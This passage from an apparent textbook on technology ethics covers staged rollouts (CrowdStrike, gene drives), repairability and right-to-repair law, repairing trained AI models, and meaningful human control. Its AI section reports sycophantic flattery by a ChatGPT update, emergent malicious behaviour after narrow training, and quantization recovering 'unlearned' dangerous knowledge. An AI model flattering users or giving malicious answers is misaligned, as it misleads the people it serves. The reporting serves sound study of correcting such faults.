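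The rule assumes that people would recognise each case, but many harms are also common for other reasons. If 1% of people have a heart attack in a given period anyway, a product that raises the figure to 1.1% would cause about three heart attacks among 3,000 users, on top of the usual thirty. Chance alone often changes the total by five or more, so even a good comparison group of that size would not reveal the problem. Yet among 100 million users, the product would again harm 100,000 people.

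Some harms also take years to appear. If the boiler controller corrodes pipes over fifteen years, a trial lasting one winter will not show it, however many homes take part. The diseases that asbestos causes typically appear decades after exposure. A company can test for some slow effects by speeding up wear in a laboratory, and it can keep monitoring the first homes as it expands. But if it installs the controller in five million homes in three years, evidence from the fifteenth year will arrive too late to prevent most of the damage.

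Other effects appear only at scale. Suppose the controllers switch on electric pumps when power is cheapest. Nobody would notice this in 500 homes scattered across a country, but if five million homes had the controllers, the pumps might all start in the same minute and overload the grid. The company could test the local cables by equipping every home in one district, but a district is too small to affect the national grid or the price of electricity.

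Pilots are often unrepresentative too. The first 500 householders may be enthusiasts with new boilers, and the company's best engineers may answer their calls within an hour. Later customers will have older boilers and wait longer for help. Choosing homes at random and including difficult ones makes the results more useful, but it also exposes people who may cope less well with a failure. Van de Poel's condition on vulnerable subjects conflicts with the need to learn how the product affects them. The company could reconcile the two by including such households in a later stage, with additional support, before the general release.

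Finally, a pilot can create supporters who want it to continue. By the end of the trial, the company has trained installers, a mayor has praised the scheme, and some residents have lower bills. There may also be commercial pressure to skip the remaining stages. These are small examples of Bergen's micro-irreversibilities. The supporters may be right, since they know the benefits first-hand, but they are poorly placed to judge harms to others. Before the trial begins, the company should write down which results would stop it, set aside money for removal, and let someone with no stake in expansion judge the results.

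### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software runs on customers' computers and watches for signs of attack. The company had about 29,000 customers, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update*. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a routine update to help Falcon detect new kinds of attack on Windows computers. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the update had crashed millions of Windows devices, The Hacker News (2024) reported.

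Withdrawing the update kept it from reaching more computers but did not restart those that had already crashed. Staff had to repair many of these by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

The error was a mismatch between the new type of update, which had 21 fields, and the software on customers' computers, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In tests, CrowdStrike had put a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. Four updates of this type in March and April worked for the same reason. On 19 July, one of two new updates required a specific match in the 21st field. The software tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed. An automatic checker had approved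 the update because it was written on the assumption that the software would supply 21 values.

The four earlier updates were in effect an unrepresentative pilot. They reached real customers without causing trouble, which increased the company's trust in its checks, but none of them used the faulty part.

CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. The company did not apply these stages to its threat updates, which it designed to respond rapidly to new attacks. Customers who had delayed new versions therefore received the faulty update along with everyone else.

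Staging works well for this kind of fault. By the rule of three, ruling out a rare harm takes a large trial, but this update crashed computers in large numbers soon after they received it, so testing it on a few dozen ordinary machines would almost certainly have revealed the problem. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to one computer in a hundred and waited an hour, it could have prevented nearly all the crashes.

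In its later analysis, CrowdStrike concluded that it should release every update of this kind in stages. Each now goes first to a small "canary" group of computers and, if it passes, to successively larger "rings". After each expansion, staff wait to collect data on crashes, false alarms and performance, and can withdraw the update if they find a problem. Customers can also choose when and where to install updates. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists the additional deployment stages as complete by 6 August, less than three weeks after the failure.

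The company also corrected the number of inputs, added a check that stops the software from reading past the end of its list, and tested every field with something other than a wildcard. These repairs matter because staging limits the damage from a fault but does not fix the fault itself.

Staging makes customers in the last ring wait longer for protection against a new attack, so the length of the wait should depend on how quickly a fault would appear and how urgent the threat is. Giving customers more control can also weaken the early tests, because if every cautious customer waits for others to go first, the early rings may contain few computers like theirs.

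### Gene drives

Some living technologies can spread on their own after a small release, unlike a CrowdStrike update, which reaches more computers only when the company expands the release. An altered gene on one chromosome of a pair normally passes to about half of an animal's offspring. A gene drive is a genetic element that raises its own share above that. In the most studied kind, an enzyme called Cas9 cuts the matching chromosome at a place set by a guide molecule, and the cell repairs the cut by copying in the drive. Nearly all the offspring then inherit it, and the process repeats in the next generation.

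Researchers hope to use gene drives to make mosquitoes unable to carry malaria, or to reduce their numbers. *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* (Noble, Adlam and colleagues, 2018) used mathematical models to show that even the least effective drives reported at the time were likely to spread widely. Some scientists had suggested that resistance to the drives would stop them spreading efficiently in the wild. In the models, resistance did prevent the drives from reaching every animal in a large population, but not from spreading widely.

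A self-spreading gene drive removes the main advantages of starting small. *Towards the genetic control of invasive species* explains that once enough animals carry a drive, it spreads without further releases. It might reach neighbouring countries, related species or, if the target is an invasive pest, the pest's native range. It may also leave no unaffected population for comparison. *Conservation demands safe gene drive* (Esvelt and Gemmell, 2017) warned of accidental spread when New Zealand was reportedly considering gene drives against invasive mammals.

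In the company example, the pilot was worth 11.8 because it would stay at one tenth of full scale if the technology proved bad. A pilot that spread to full scale by itself would be worth only 2.8, even if it showed for certain whether the technology was good or bad, because the company could no longer act on what it had learned.

Scientists have proposed releasing a second gene drive to overwrite a harmful one. But *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* points out that this would leave more synthetic genetic material in the wild population. The second drive might limit the harm, but it would not restore the population to its earlier state.

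#### Self-limiting designs

Several designs aim to make a small release stay small.

- A high-threshold drive spreads only if a large share of the population already carries it. A few animals that wander into another area are too few to start it there.
- A split drive separates the parts needed for copying, for example by putting Cas9 elsewhere in the genome. That part passes on by ordinary inheritance, so it does not multiply along with the rest, and the drive runs down as it becomes rarer.
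- A daisy-chain drive has several parts in sequence, each of which makes the next one spread. The first has nothing to drive it, so it gradually disappears. The second then stops spreading and declines, and so on along the chain.

*Split versions of Cleave and Rescue selfish genetic elements* describes self-limiting drives as attractive because they lose driving power at a predictable rate, which does not depend on rivers, mountains or how far the animals travel. But *Combating mosquito-borne diseases using genetic control technologies* notes that a split drive, which is self-limiting, can still become common and persist for a long time after a large release, though a few escaped animals could not make it common. The review suggests that this may make split drives suitable for a phased programme.

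The evidence for daisy chains is weaker. *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* supports the idea with mathematical models, which suggest that the drive would not spread indefinitely from one population to the next. In 2020, the European Food Safety Authority still called such drives theoretical in its *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines* and expected only some degree of geographical restriction.

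#### Field trials

Researchers can also divide the testing into phases, starting with animals in sealed laboratories and then releasing modified animals that carry no gene drive. The research group Target Malaria reached this second phase in Burkina Faso, after obtaining permits from the biosafety and environmental agencies, approval from an ethics committee and the agreement of communities at the field sites. On 11 August 2025 its scientists released about 16,000 male mosquitoes, modified to produce almost exclusively male offspring, in the village of Souroukoudingan, according to *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025).

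Target Malaria records that the authorities suspended the work a week later and that the research ministry announced the end of the project on 22 August. APA News reported that officials had sealed the project's facilities and would destroy the remaining samples. The government could stop the experiment at this stage because the released mosquitoes had no gene drive to spread their modification. But the episode also shows that permits and local agreement do not guarantee lasting political support, and the early end left the scientists little time to learn from the release.

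In Tanzania, the Transmission Zero programme is following a similar sequence. Its scientists want to first release mosquitoes that carry only an antimalarial modification, then add the gene drive if the modification proves safe and effective. The programme aims to complete its regulatory file by the end of 2026, and field trials could begin in early 2027 at the earliest, according to Imperial College London's *Mosquito modification programme aiming to eliminate malaria receives US$15m*.

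The Tanzanian team has so far tested its mosquitoes only in containment. *Gene-drive-capable mosquitoes suppress patient-derived malaria in Tanzania* (2026) reports that the modification strongly inhibited malaria parasites taken from naturally infected children. Like a split drive, the modification spreads at a higher rate only when a second strain of mosquito supplies Cas9. Duncan, in *Imperial-led project brings gene-drive mosquitoes closer to reality in Africa*, writes that the team must still complete risk assessments and further consultation before any release.

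The Ifakara Health Institute's *Ifakara, partners discuss progress in gene drive research for malaria control* (June 2026) describes studies of the mosquitoes already living in Ukerewe, an island district in Lake Victoria, to prepare for possible trials. These studies will give scientists a baseline for judging any later change. Scientists at the institute expect Africa's first trial of gene-drive mosquitoes by 2029, according to Nation.Africa's *'Gene drive mosquitoes’ set for 2029 release to fight malaria*.

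Testing a gene drive in stages leaves a gap in the evidence. A trial of modified mosquitoes without the drive can show whether they survive in the wild and whether they transmit less malaria, but not how far a drive would spread or how quickly resistance would develop. A self-limiting drive could provide some of that evidence, but a self-sustaining one might still behave differently, so moving to it would remain a large step.

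Each additional phase also takes time while people die of malaria. Fredros Okumu, in *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* (Think Global Health, August 2026), cites a WHO estimate of 610,000 malaria deaths in 2024 and urges African countries to test gene drives themselves. If a drive prevented a tenth of that many deaths each year, a year's delay would mean about 61,000 more deaths. That is a strong reason to begin the early phases promptly and prepare the later ones in parallel, but a weaker reason to skip a phase, because a failed release could set back the technology and harm people who never agreed to it.

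Governments are still working out who should decide. In 2025, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species, according to EnvironNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology* (2025). WHO's *African countries chart path for safe use of emerging genetic technologies* describes a May 2026 workshop where experts from 15 African countries worked on a regional plan for these technologies that includes their effects across borders. Neighbouring countries need a say before anyone releases a self-sustaining gene drive, because they may have no practical way to refuse it later.

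## What makes a technology repairable

When CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update, the computers that had already crashed stayed down until somebody fixed them. Their owners wanted to get them working again rather than give up computers.

Repairability is how easily people can find and fix a technology's faults. It differs from reversibility because people who repair a technology get it working again, often in a changed form, instead of withdrawing it. *Rethinking Repair* (Jackson, 2014) gives the early internet as an example. Engineers repeatedly worked around the limits of its protocols, and some of the qualities people now value in the network are by-products of those fixes.

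Engineers mend the internet every day, so it is repairable even though Kornwachs classes it as strongly irreversible. A smoke alarm with a sealed ten-year battery is reversible but not repairable, because a householder can replace it with another model in five minutes but cannot mend it. Collingridge's corrigibility differs from both because it describes a decision rather than the resulting equipment.

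### The conditions for repair

To repair a technology, someone first has to notice the fault and then locate it. A burst pipe is obvious, but a clinic can rely for years on a thermometer that reads two degrees low without noticing. Places Journal's *Repair Manual* retells a designer's story about a 1980s television with its circuit diagram taped to the back, so any technician who opened the set could see how it worked.

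People repairing a device also have to be able to reach the faulty part. In the 2012 MacBook Pro, Apple fused the display to the glass, soldered the memory to the circuit board and glued the battery to the case. Someone who knew that only the display panel had failed still had to buy the whole display assembly. Jackson quotes Kyle Wiens of iFixit, a company that sells parts and publishes repair guides, as calling it the least repairable laptop his team had taken apart.

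Repair also takes spare parts, tools and instructions, a person with the skill to use them, and the legal right to make the repair. A contract may forbid owners from opening a machine, and copyright law may forbid them from bypassing a software lock.

Finally, it must be possible to keep a technology working after its maker closes or stops supporting it. Anyone can replace a standard bolt decades after the factory has closed, but a device that must contact its maker's server before it starts will stop working when the company turns the server off. Sandberg notes in *Your eyes will be discontinued* that many "smart" products already fail this way, a failure known as "bricking".

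A repair fails if any of these conditions is missing. Whether they hold also depends on who is attempting the repair. Owners of the 2012 MacBook could mail it to Apple and pay $200 for a new battery, but the laptop was much harder for anyone else to repair.

### Availability

Engineers measure the combined effect of failures and repairs as availability, the share of time a system is in working order:

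A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average time a system runs before it fails, and mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time from a failure until the system works again. A device that rarely fails can still have lower availability than one that fails more often, if it takes much longer to repair.

| | Device 1 | Device 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MTBF | 1,000 hours | 500 hours |
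| MTTR | 100 hours | 5 hours |
| Availability | 1,000 / 1,100 ≈ 91% | 500 / 505 ≈ 99% |
| Failures in a year of constant use | about 8 | about 17 |
| Hours out of order in that year | about 796 | about 87 |

The second device fails twice as often but spends only about a ninth as long out of order. The makers of the first device could match that by making it run ten times as long between failures or by cutting the average repair from 100 hours to 10. Stocking a spare part locally may be a much cheaper way to do this than redesigning the machine.

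Measured availability depends on what people count as repair time. Some manufacturers count only the hours a technician spends working, which leaves out, for example, a three-week wait for a part. It also weights all lost hours equally. An aircraft engine that stopped in flight 17 times a year would be unacceptable even if it always restarted within minutes.

### From lost time to harm

A system can also be running and doing damage, in which case the formula counts it as available. For faults like these, the time before anyone notices matters as much as the repair itself. If a fault harms each exposed person at a steady rate, then:

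Harm = *h* × *n* × (*T*d + *T*r)

Here *h* is the harm per person per day, *n* is the number of people exposed, *T*d is the time until somebody detects the fault, and *T*r is the time from detection until the repair reaches everyone.

Suppose 200,000 people own a blood-pressure monitor that reads too low. The maker takes 30 days to discover the fault and 2 days to correct the software, so people rely on false readings for 200,000 × 32 = 6.4 million person-days. Halving the repair time would reduce the total only to 6.2 million, while halving the detection time would reduce it to 3.4 million. A company in this position should spend any additional money on monitoring complaints rather than on correcting software faster.

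The formula also shows how repair and staged deployment work together. If only 2,000 people had the monitor, the maker might need 300 days to notice the error, because fewer people would report it. The exposure would be only about 604,000 person-days, less than a tenth of the original. But correcting the monitor does not cure a patient who has already had a stroke, and that patient can only be compensated.

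### The ethical case for repair

Jackson asks what people would notice about technology if they started from breakdown instead of invention. He argues that everything decays, so an invention stays useful only as long as somebody maintains it and adapts it to local conditions. The people who do this work need ingenuity but get much less recognition than designers. They may also know things that designers and users don't, because a breakdown exposes workings that nobody thinks about while a machine runs smoothly.

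Jackson then draws on the ethics of care, a school of feminist philosophy that bases moral duties on particular relationships of dependence instead of universal rules. He extends this to objects, asking whether people can have a moral relationship with the things they make and use. Many readers will doubt that people have duties to objects, but the case for repair does not require such duties, because people who sell a product plausibly owe something to those who come to depend on it.

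Jackson warns against treating repair as noble in itself, since people also repaired and sustained the production systems of Nazi Germany. The people who benefit are also not always the ones who bear the burdens. He writes that, by some estimates, 80% of the world's commercial ships end up on beaches in Bangladesh or India, where workers with blowtorches take them apart for steel and other materials. Owners send them there partly to avoid responsibilities they would have elsewhere.

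A second argument is for *Fehlerfreundlichkeit*, or error-friendliness, the subject of a 1984 essay by Christine and Ernst von Weizsäcker that Kornwachs cites. An error-friendly system allows for mistakes, keeps their consequences small and lets people learn from them. A word processor with an undo command and a version history is error-friendly because writers can see what went wrong and try something else. A machine that silently compensates for a failing part only tolerates the error, and may hide it until the spare capacity runs out. Since nobody can foresee every fault in a new technology, designers have good reason to make faults visible and easy to correct as well as rare.

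The third argument is that people who can repair a product, or choose who repairs it, depend less on its maker. They do not have to accept the maker's price, timetable or decision that the product is obsolete. This matters most for products that people cannot easily do without.

### What the law requires

The European Union's main law on the subject is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on common rules promoting the repair of goods* (2024), numbered 2024/1799. It deals mainly with faults for which the seller is no longer liable. For the products it lists, manufacturers must:

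- repair a product when a consumer asks, unless repair is impossible, either free or at a reasonable price and within a reasonable time;
- publish typical repair prices, and charge prices for parts and tools that do not deter repair;
- avoid contract terms, hardware and software that impede repair, unless they have "legitimate and objective" reasons;
- accept products that somebody else has already repaired.

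Manufacturers may not stop independent repairers from using second-hand, compatible or 3D-printed parts that comply with safety and intellectual property law. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the duty to repair passes to its authorised representative in the EU, to the importer if there is no representative, or to the distributor if there is no importer either. The article that creates the duty does not assign it to anyone else if a European manufacturer goes bankrupt.

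The rules have applied since 31 July 2026, and Germany's version took effect on 23 July, according to Pinsent Masons' *Manufacturers face extra repair requirements as new legislation takes effect* (2026). *New rights for consumers* (2026), from the European federation of consumer organisations (BEUC), lists washing machines, dishwashers, refrigerators, vacuum cleaners, phones, tablets and servers among the covered products. The European Commission added domestic space heaters from 31 July. Consumers who choose repair over replacement while the seller is still liable get at least 12 more months of legal guarantee, according to the Commission's *Right to repair* (2026). The Commission expects an online platform for finding repairers to open in 2027.

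Early evidence on compliance is mixed. Smartphones have had to meet separate EU repairability rules since June 2025. When BEUC and its members checked the market in early 2026, they found better access to parts and instructions for phones than for vacuum cleaners, which lacked the same rules, and judged the phone instructions good enough for most repairs. But *One Year Into EU Ecodesign Rules* (Opsomer, 2026) reports that 80% of smartphones still lacked the repair information the law requires. Opsomer works for iFixit, which has a commercial interest in repair. Both findings could be true if the best-known brands publish good manuals and many smaller ones publish none.

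In 2021, France began requiring sellers to display a repairability index. Manufacturers score their own products out of 10 on five equally weighted criteria: documentation, ease of disassembly, availability of spare parts, price of those parts relative to the product, and a criterion specific to the type of product. An EU score has since replaced the index for smartphones, and France has been moving televisions and washing machines to a broader durability index that also covers reliability.

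The index lets buyers compare products before paying, which a right to repair does not do by itself. But it adds up scores for conditions that are all necessary for repair, so a product with full marks on four criteria and none for disassembly would score 8 out of 10, even if nobody could open it without breaking it.

### Objections to a right to repair

Manufacturers object that amateur repairs are dangerous, since a punctured lithium battery can catch fire and a badly repaired gas boiler can kill neighbours as well as the owner. The directive addresses this risk by requiring replacement parts to meet safety law, but it also states that false claims about the dangers of independent repair may be an unfair commercial practice. *Nixing the Fix* (2021), a US Federal Trade Commission report to Congress, found "scant evidence" for manufacturers' justifications of repair restrictions. This does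 not prove that independent repair is safe, because few people keep records of injuries from bad repairs, although manufacturers had every reason to produce them.

Security justifies some restrictions on repair better than others. A tool that resets a phone's lock would be useful to thieves, and software that ties parts to one phone makes stolen parts harder to sell. Neither is a reason to stop an owner from replacing a battery. Regulators can therefore ask manufacturers to justify each restriction separately.

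Cost is the most persistent obstacle to repairability. Defenders of the 2012 MacBook said that a thin laptop could not be easy to open, that most people would throw a broken one away anyway, and that customers had shown their preference by buying it. The last claim looked less certain after July 2012, when Apple withdrew 39 products from EPEAT, an environmental rating system that required easy disassembly with common tools. Universities and city governments said they would review their purchases, and Apple rejoined on 13 July. Large buyers evidently cared about the rating, though this does not show how much an individual would pay for a laptop that is easy to open.

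Even a product that is easy to repair may not be worth repairing. If a new washing machine costs €600 and lasts ten years, it costs €60 a year. A €150 repair that adds three years to an old one costs €50 a year, so it is worth doing, but at €200 the same repair costs about €67 a year and is not. Small changes in the price of parts and labour can decide whether people use their rights. Euronews' *Right to repair* (2026) reported in September that these prices still kept Europeans from fixing their gadgets. The directive requires a "reasonable" price without setting a figure, so much will depend on how courts and national authorities interpret the word.

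The directive does not fully settle the conflict between repair and intellectual property. Companies need some protection for designs and software that cost them a lot to develop, and the directive accepts protecting intellectual property as a legitimate reason to impede repair. But almost every modern appliance contains copyrighted software, so if authorities read this exception broadly, it could cancel much of the rule against impeding repair.

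### Second Sight's retinal implants

The Argus II, made by the American company Second Sight, gave some blind people a crude form of sight. A camera on a pair of glasses sent video to a processor worn on the body, which reduced it to 60 points and transmitted them to electrodes on the retina. European regulators approved the device in 2011 and American regulators in 2013, and surgeons implanted it in more than 350 people. One recipient, Terry Byland, could make out people's movements and stay between the white lines of a crosswalk.

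Strickland and Harris (2022), in *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark*, describe how the support ended. In July 2019 Second Sight told users it would stop making the device but promised them the same level of support. In March 2020 it ran out of money. It laid off more than 80 of its 108 employees, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*, and did not tell the users. Ross Doerr, who had received his implant the year before, heard rumours about the company and rang his therapist. The therapist told him about the layoffs and said he would not get the software upgrades he was expecting.

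Nobody could ever repair Second Sight's implant inside the eye. Barbara Campbell's shut down in 2013, years before the company collapsed, and never worked again. The external glasses and processing unit were easy to replace while Second Sight supplied them. When one man's unit broke in November 2020, he had to appeal to other people to find a refurbished one.

The availability formula can quantify the change. Suppose a processing unit runs for three years on average. If the company replaces it within a week, the user has a working system more than 99% of the time. If finding a second-hand unit takes a year, availability drops to 75%. Once no units are left, the repair time has no limit and long-run availability is zero, even though the implant may still work perfectly.

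Documentation disappeared along with the staff. Doerr's dentist was afraid to take an X-ray because nobody could confirm that it was safe. When a doctor suspected a brain tumour, Doerr could not find out whether he could have an MRI scan. Because repairs were unavailable, people also changed how they used implants that still worked. Upworthy Science reports that Doerr mostly stopped using his, partly for fear of wearing it out.

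Users could not simply reverse the decision either. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* points out that removing such a device requires surgery, which has its own risks. Users therefore had to choose between an operation and keeping hardware in the eye that might fail and complicate later medical care.

Second Sight could have set aside money for the support it promised in July 2019, and it could have warned users when the money ran out. It could have done both even though a small company cannot promise to survive and, according to Byland, the engineers tried hard. The device was also never certain to last, but the promise concerned support. *An update on visual prosthesis* puts the device's life at around five years, although Byland's two implants, from 2004 and 2015, were both still working in 2022.

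Doctors and other experts have since agreed on a definition of abandonment for neurological devices, described in *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*. Abandonment includes failing to give patients the basic information they need for consent, to provide reasonable medical, technical or financial support before the end of a device's labelled lifetime, or to deal with immediate safety needs. Doerr lost his support within about a year, so his is a clear case unless his device's labelled lifetime was even shorter.

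A legal right to repair would have done little for these patients. Medical implants are not on the EU directive's list, and 350 customers scattered around the world are too few to attract an independent repair business. Regulators could protect patients better by requiring a company to deposit its designs, software and safety data with a third party before it implants anything, and to set aside money for spare parts. That would raise the cost of devices for rare conditions, and some might never reach patients. Regulators could reduce the burden by accepting shared standards for external parts, so that one supplier could serve several implants.

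The users' position remains uncertain. MedTech Dive reports that the technology passed to a subsidiary, Cortigent, after a merger in 2022, and that Cortigent had seven employees in December 2024 and acknowledged that the layoffs had made it harder to support existing users. In August 2026, Cortigent's parent agreed to merge it into a company that had sold off its own business. Koff (2026) notes in *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home* that Cortigent's auditors doubted it could keep operating. Cortigent's plans centre on Orion, an implant placed on the brain.

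### Repairing a trained AI model

A trained AI model is hard to repair because its faults can seldom be traced to a single part that developers could remove. Its behaviour comes from billions of weights, most of which contribute to many abilities at once. Developers can add filters or written instructions around the model, train it further on better examples, edit selected weights, or retrain it from scratch on different data.

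Restoring an earlier version is sometimes quicker than repairing the current one. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update to its GPT-4o model had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company changed the model's instructions as a stopgap and restored the earlier version within days.

A small amount of further training can correct some faults. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers studied models that had started to give malicious answers on many subjects after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the correction would survive later changes to the model.

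Targeted edits have done worse under realistic conditions. Researchers had reported success rates of about 96% for methods that change a single fact in a model. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a rate of 38.5% when the model had to answer without help. Earlier tests had supplied the correct preceding words as the model wrote, so one mistake could not lead to another. The methods broke down when used to make 1,000 edits in succession, as a developer might when correcting errors over time.

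Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private data or instructions for making a weapon. It often hides the knowledge instead of removing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. Quantization rounds each weight to a lower precision so that a model can run on cheaper hardware. Models trained with unlearning methods designed to preserve their other abilities kept on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before quantization, and 83% after quantization to four bits. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding largely cancelled the change.

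More lasting corrections come closer to rebuilding the model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts on dangerous biology before training began. The resulting models resisted attempts to teach them the subject for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times better than models corrected after training. They could still use such information if a user supplied it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a partly reset copy of a corrected model to imitate the original. The copy was as robust as a model retrained from scratch on clean data, and took 60–80% as much computation. When a repair takes that much computation, developers have to weigh it against replacing the model, as with the washing machine.

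Apart from OpenAI's study, these experiments used models much smaller than today's leading ones, so the exact figures may not carry over. Developers still have reason to retest a correction after every later change, including those that seem to affect only speed or cost.

Who can repair an AI model depends on who holds its weights. People who use a model over the internet can report a fault but have to wait for the developer to correct it. People who have downloaded the weights can correct the model themselves and keep it running after the developer stops supporting it, but they can also use further training to remove the developer's safety corrections.

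## What meaningful human control means

People can withdraw or repair a technology only if somebody notices that it is going wrong and has the power to act. When a machine makes choices by itself, as a self-driving car does, it may be unclear who that person is, or whether it is fair to blame anyone for the result. A machine is under meaningful human control when it responds to human reasons and some person is rightly responsible for what it does.

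### Origins in the debate on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In 2013 Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, called on the UK government to insist on "meaningful human control" over each individual attack. Article 36 set three requirements for this control. The people planning an attack must have adequate information about the target area, the objective and the weapon's effects. An operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

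Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) explain in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* why many governments that were unenthusiastic about a complete ban welcomed the phrase "meaningful human control". It allowed some automation, people without technical training could understand it, and it let diplomats avoid the old argument about what counts as "autonomous".

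In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, an early analysis of what the phrase might require, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) imagined a person in a room who has to press a button whenever a light bulb goes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person knows nothing about the target or the consequences, so the control is far from meaningful. A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft too distant to see also relies entirely on sensors and computers. But the pilot knows what the missile does, what the target probably is and why the attack might be lawful, and uses that knowledge to decide whether to fire.

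Horowitz and Scharre also warned against setting the standard too high. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, proposed that commanders must have full awareness of the target area and a means of calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that nobody has had full awareness of a target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. At least 30 countries already had defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles under human supervision, because people would be too slow to approve each shot.

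Their own definition has three parts. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. Finally, designers have built and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

### The responsibility gap

Suppose an autonomous drone mistakes a farm vehicle for a tank and kills the family inside. The programmers had warned that the drone sometimes makes mistakes. The commander who launched it did not choose the target and could not have predicted this error. Punishing the drone would be pointless. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where a machine does something that would normally be somebody's fault, but no person had enough control to be responsible for it.

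*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) recounts how the philosopher Robert Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine could be held responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon, and found none of them satisfactory. Because Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to answer for the deaths in it, he concluded that armies should not use such weapons. Horowitz and Scharre describe a real case that comes close, in which the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed their pilots early in the Iraq War of 2003.

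Veluwenkamp distinguishes two worries that people often treat as one. The first is that nobody is responsible. The second is that somebody is responsible, but nobody can tell who, perhaps because hundreds of people worked on the system.

A law could name someone to pay compensation, and for many accidents that may be enough. Criminal responsibility is harder to assign, because it usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act otherwise. A rule that blamed the nearest operator whether or not these conditions were met would be unfair, and courts might refuse to apply it. Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist. Veluwenkamp notes that even they have a reason to care about control, because the right person should have it.

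### From free will to machines

The main philosophical account is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It starts from the debate on free will, where compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if earlier causes fully explain those actions. Some of their opponents think responsibility requires a special human power to escape such causes, in which case handing a decision to a machine might automatically end responsibility for it. Compatibilists need not accept this, so their theories allow that people can be responsible for what they do through machines.

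They chose the theory of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. Guidance control requires the mechanism that led to the action, meaning the process by which the person came to act, to meet two conditions.

1. The mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. In a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and lead the person to act on it. Somebody with a severe fear of open spaces may see that a stranger in the street needs help and still be unable to go outside. That person's mechanism fails the condition.
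2. The mechanism is the person's own. They see that their choices affect the world, and that others may praise or blame them for it. People who decide an important matter by tossing a coin have adopted the coin as their method and cannot blame it afterwards. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but the reasons are somebody else's.

Fischer and Ravizza had in mind a mechanism inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended it to include machines and other people. If a commander attacks with a drone, the drone, its software and the staff who operate it are all part of the process that leads to the attack. The whole arrangement must then meet both conditions.

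### Tracking and tracing

The first requirement is tracking, which means that a system under meaningful human control has to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. The term "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to define knowledge. Roughly, a person who knows that something is true would not believe it if it were false, and would still believe it if circumstances were slightly different but it remained true. A thermometer tracks temperature in this sense because its reading would have been different in a colder room.

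Correct results are therefore not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly. In the training pictures, most of the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, so the classifier had learned to detect snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf, but this flaw would have shown up only when the background changed.

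The second requirement is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink before driving.

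Tracing helps identify who is responsible after an accident, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven care at least as much about preventing accidents. Someone who understands a system's weaknesses and expects to answer for them has the knowledge and the motive to prevent harm.

### One car, several faults

Suppose a company sells a self-driving car for use in town, and the car meets both conditions. It reliably recognises children and slows down when one seems about to step into the road, because its designers put children's safety above getting the passenger there on time. The company's safety director knows when the sensors are unreliable, can restrict the car's use, and accepts that people will hold her responsible for accidents.

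Now suppose that nearly all the children in the car's training pictures were on marked crossings. The car has learned to slow down for the painted stripes and does not slow down for a child anywhere else. The director could have found this in the test records and knows that she must answer for it, so the car still meets the tracing condition. It fails the tracking condition because it responds to the stripes rather than to the child. Its safety record may still be excellent if no child has yet run out in front of it from between parked cars.

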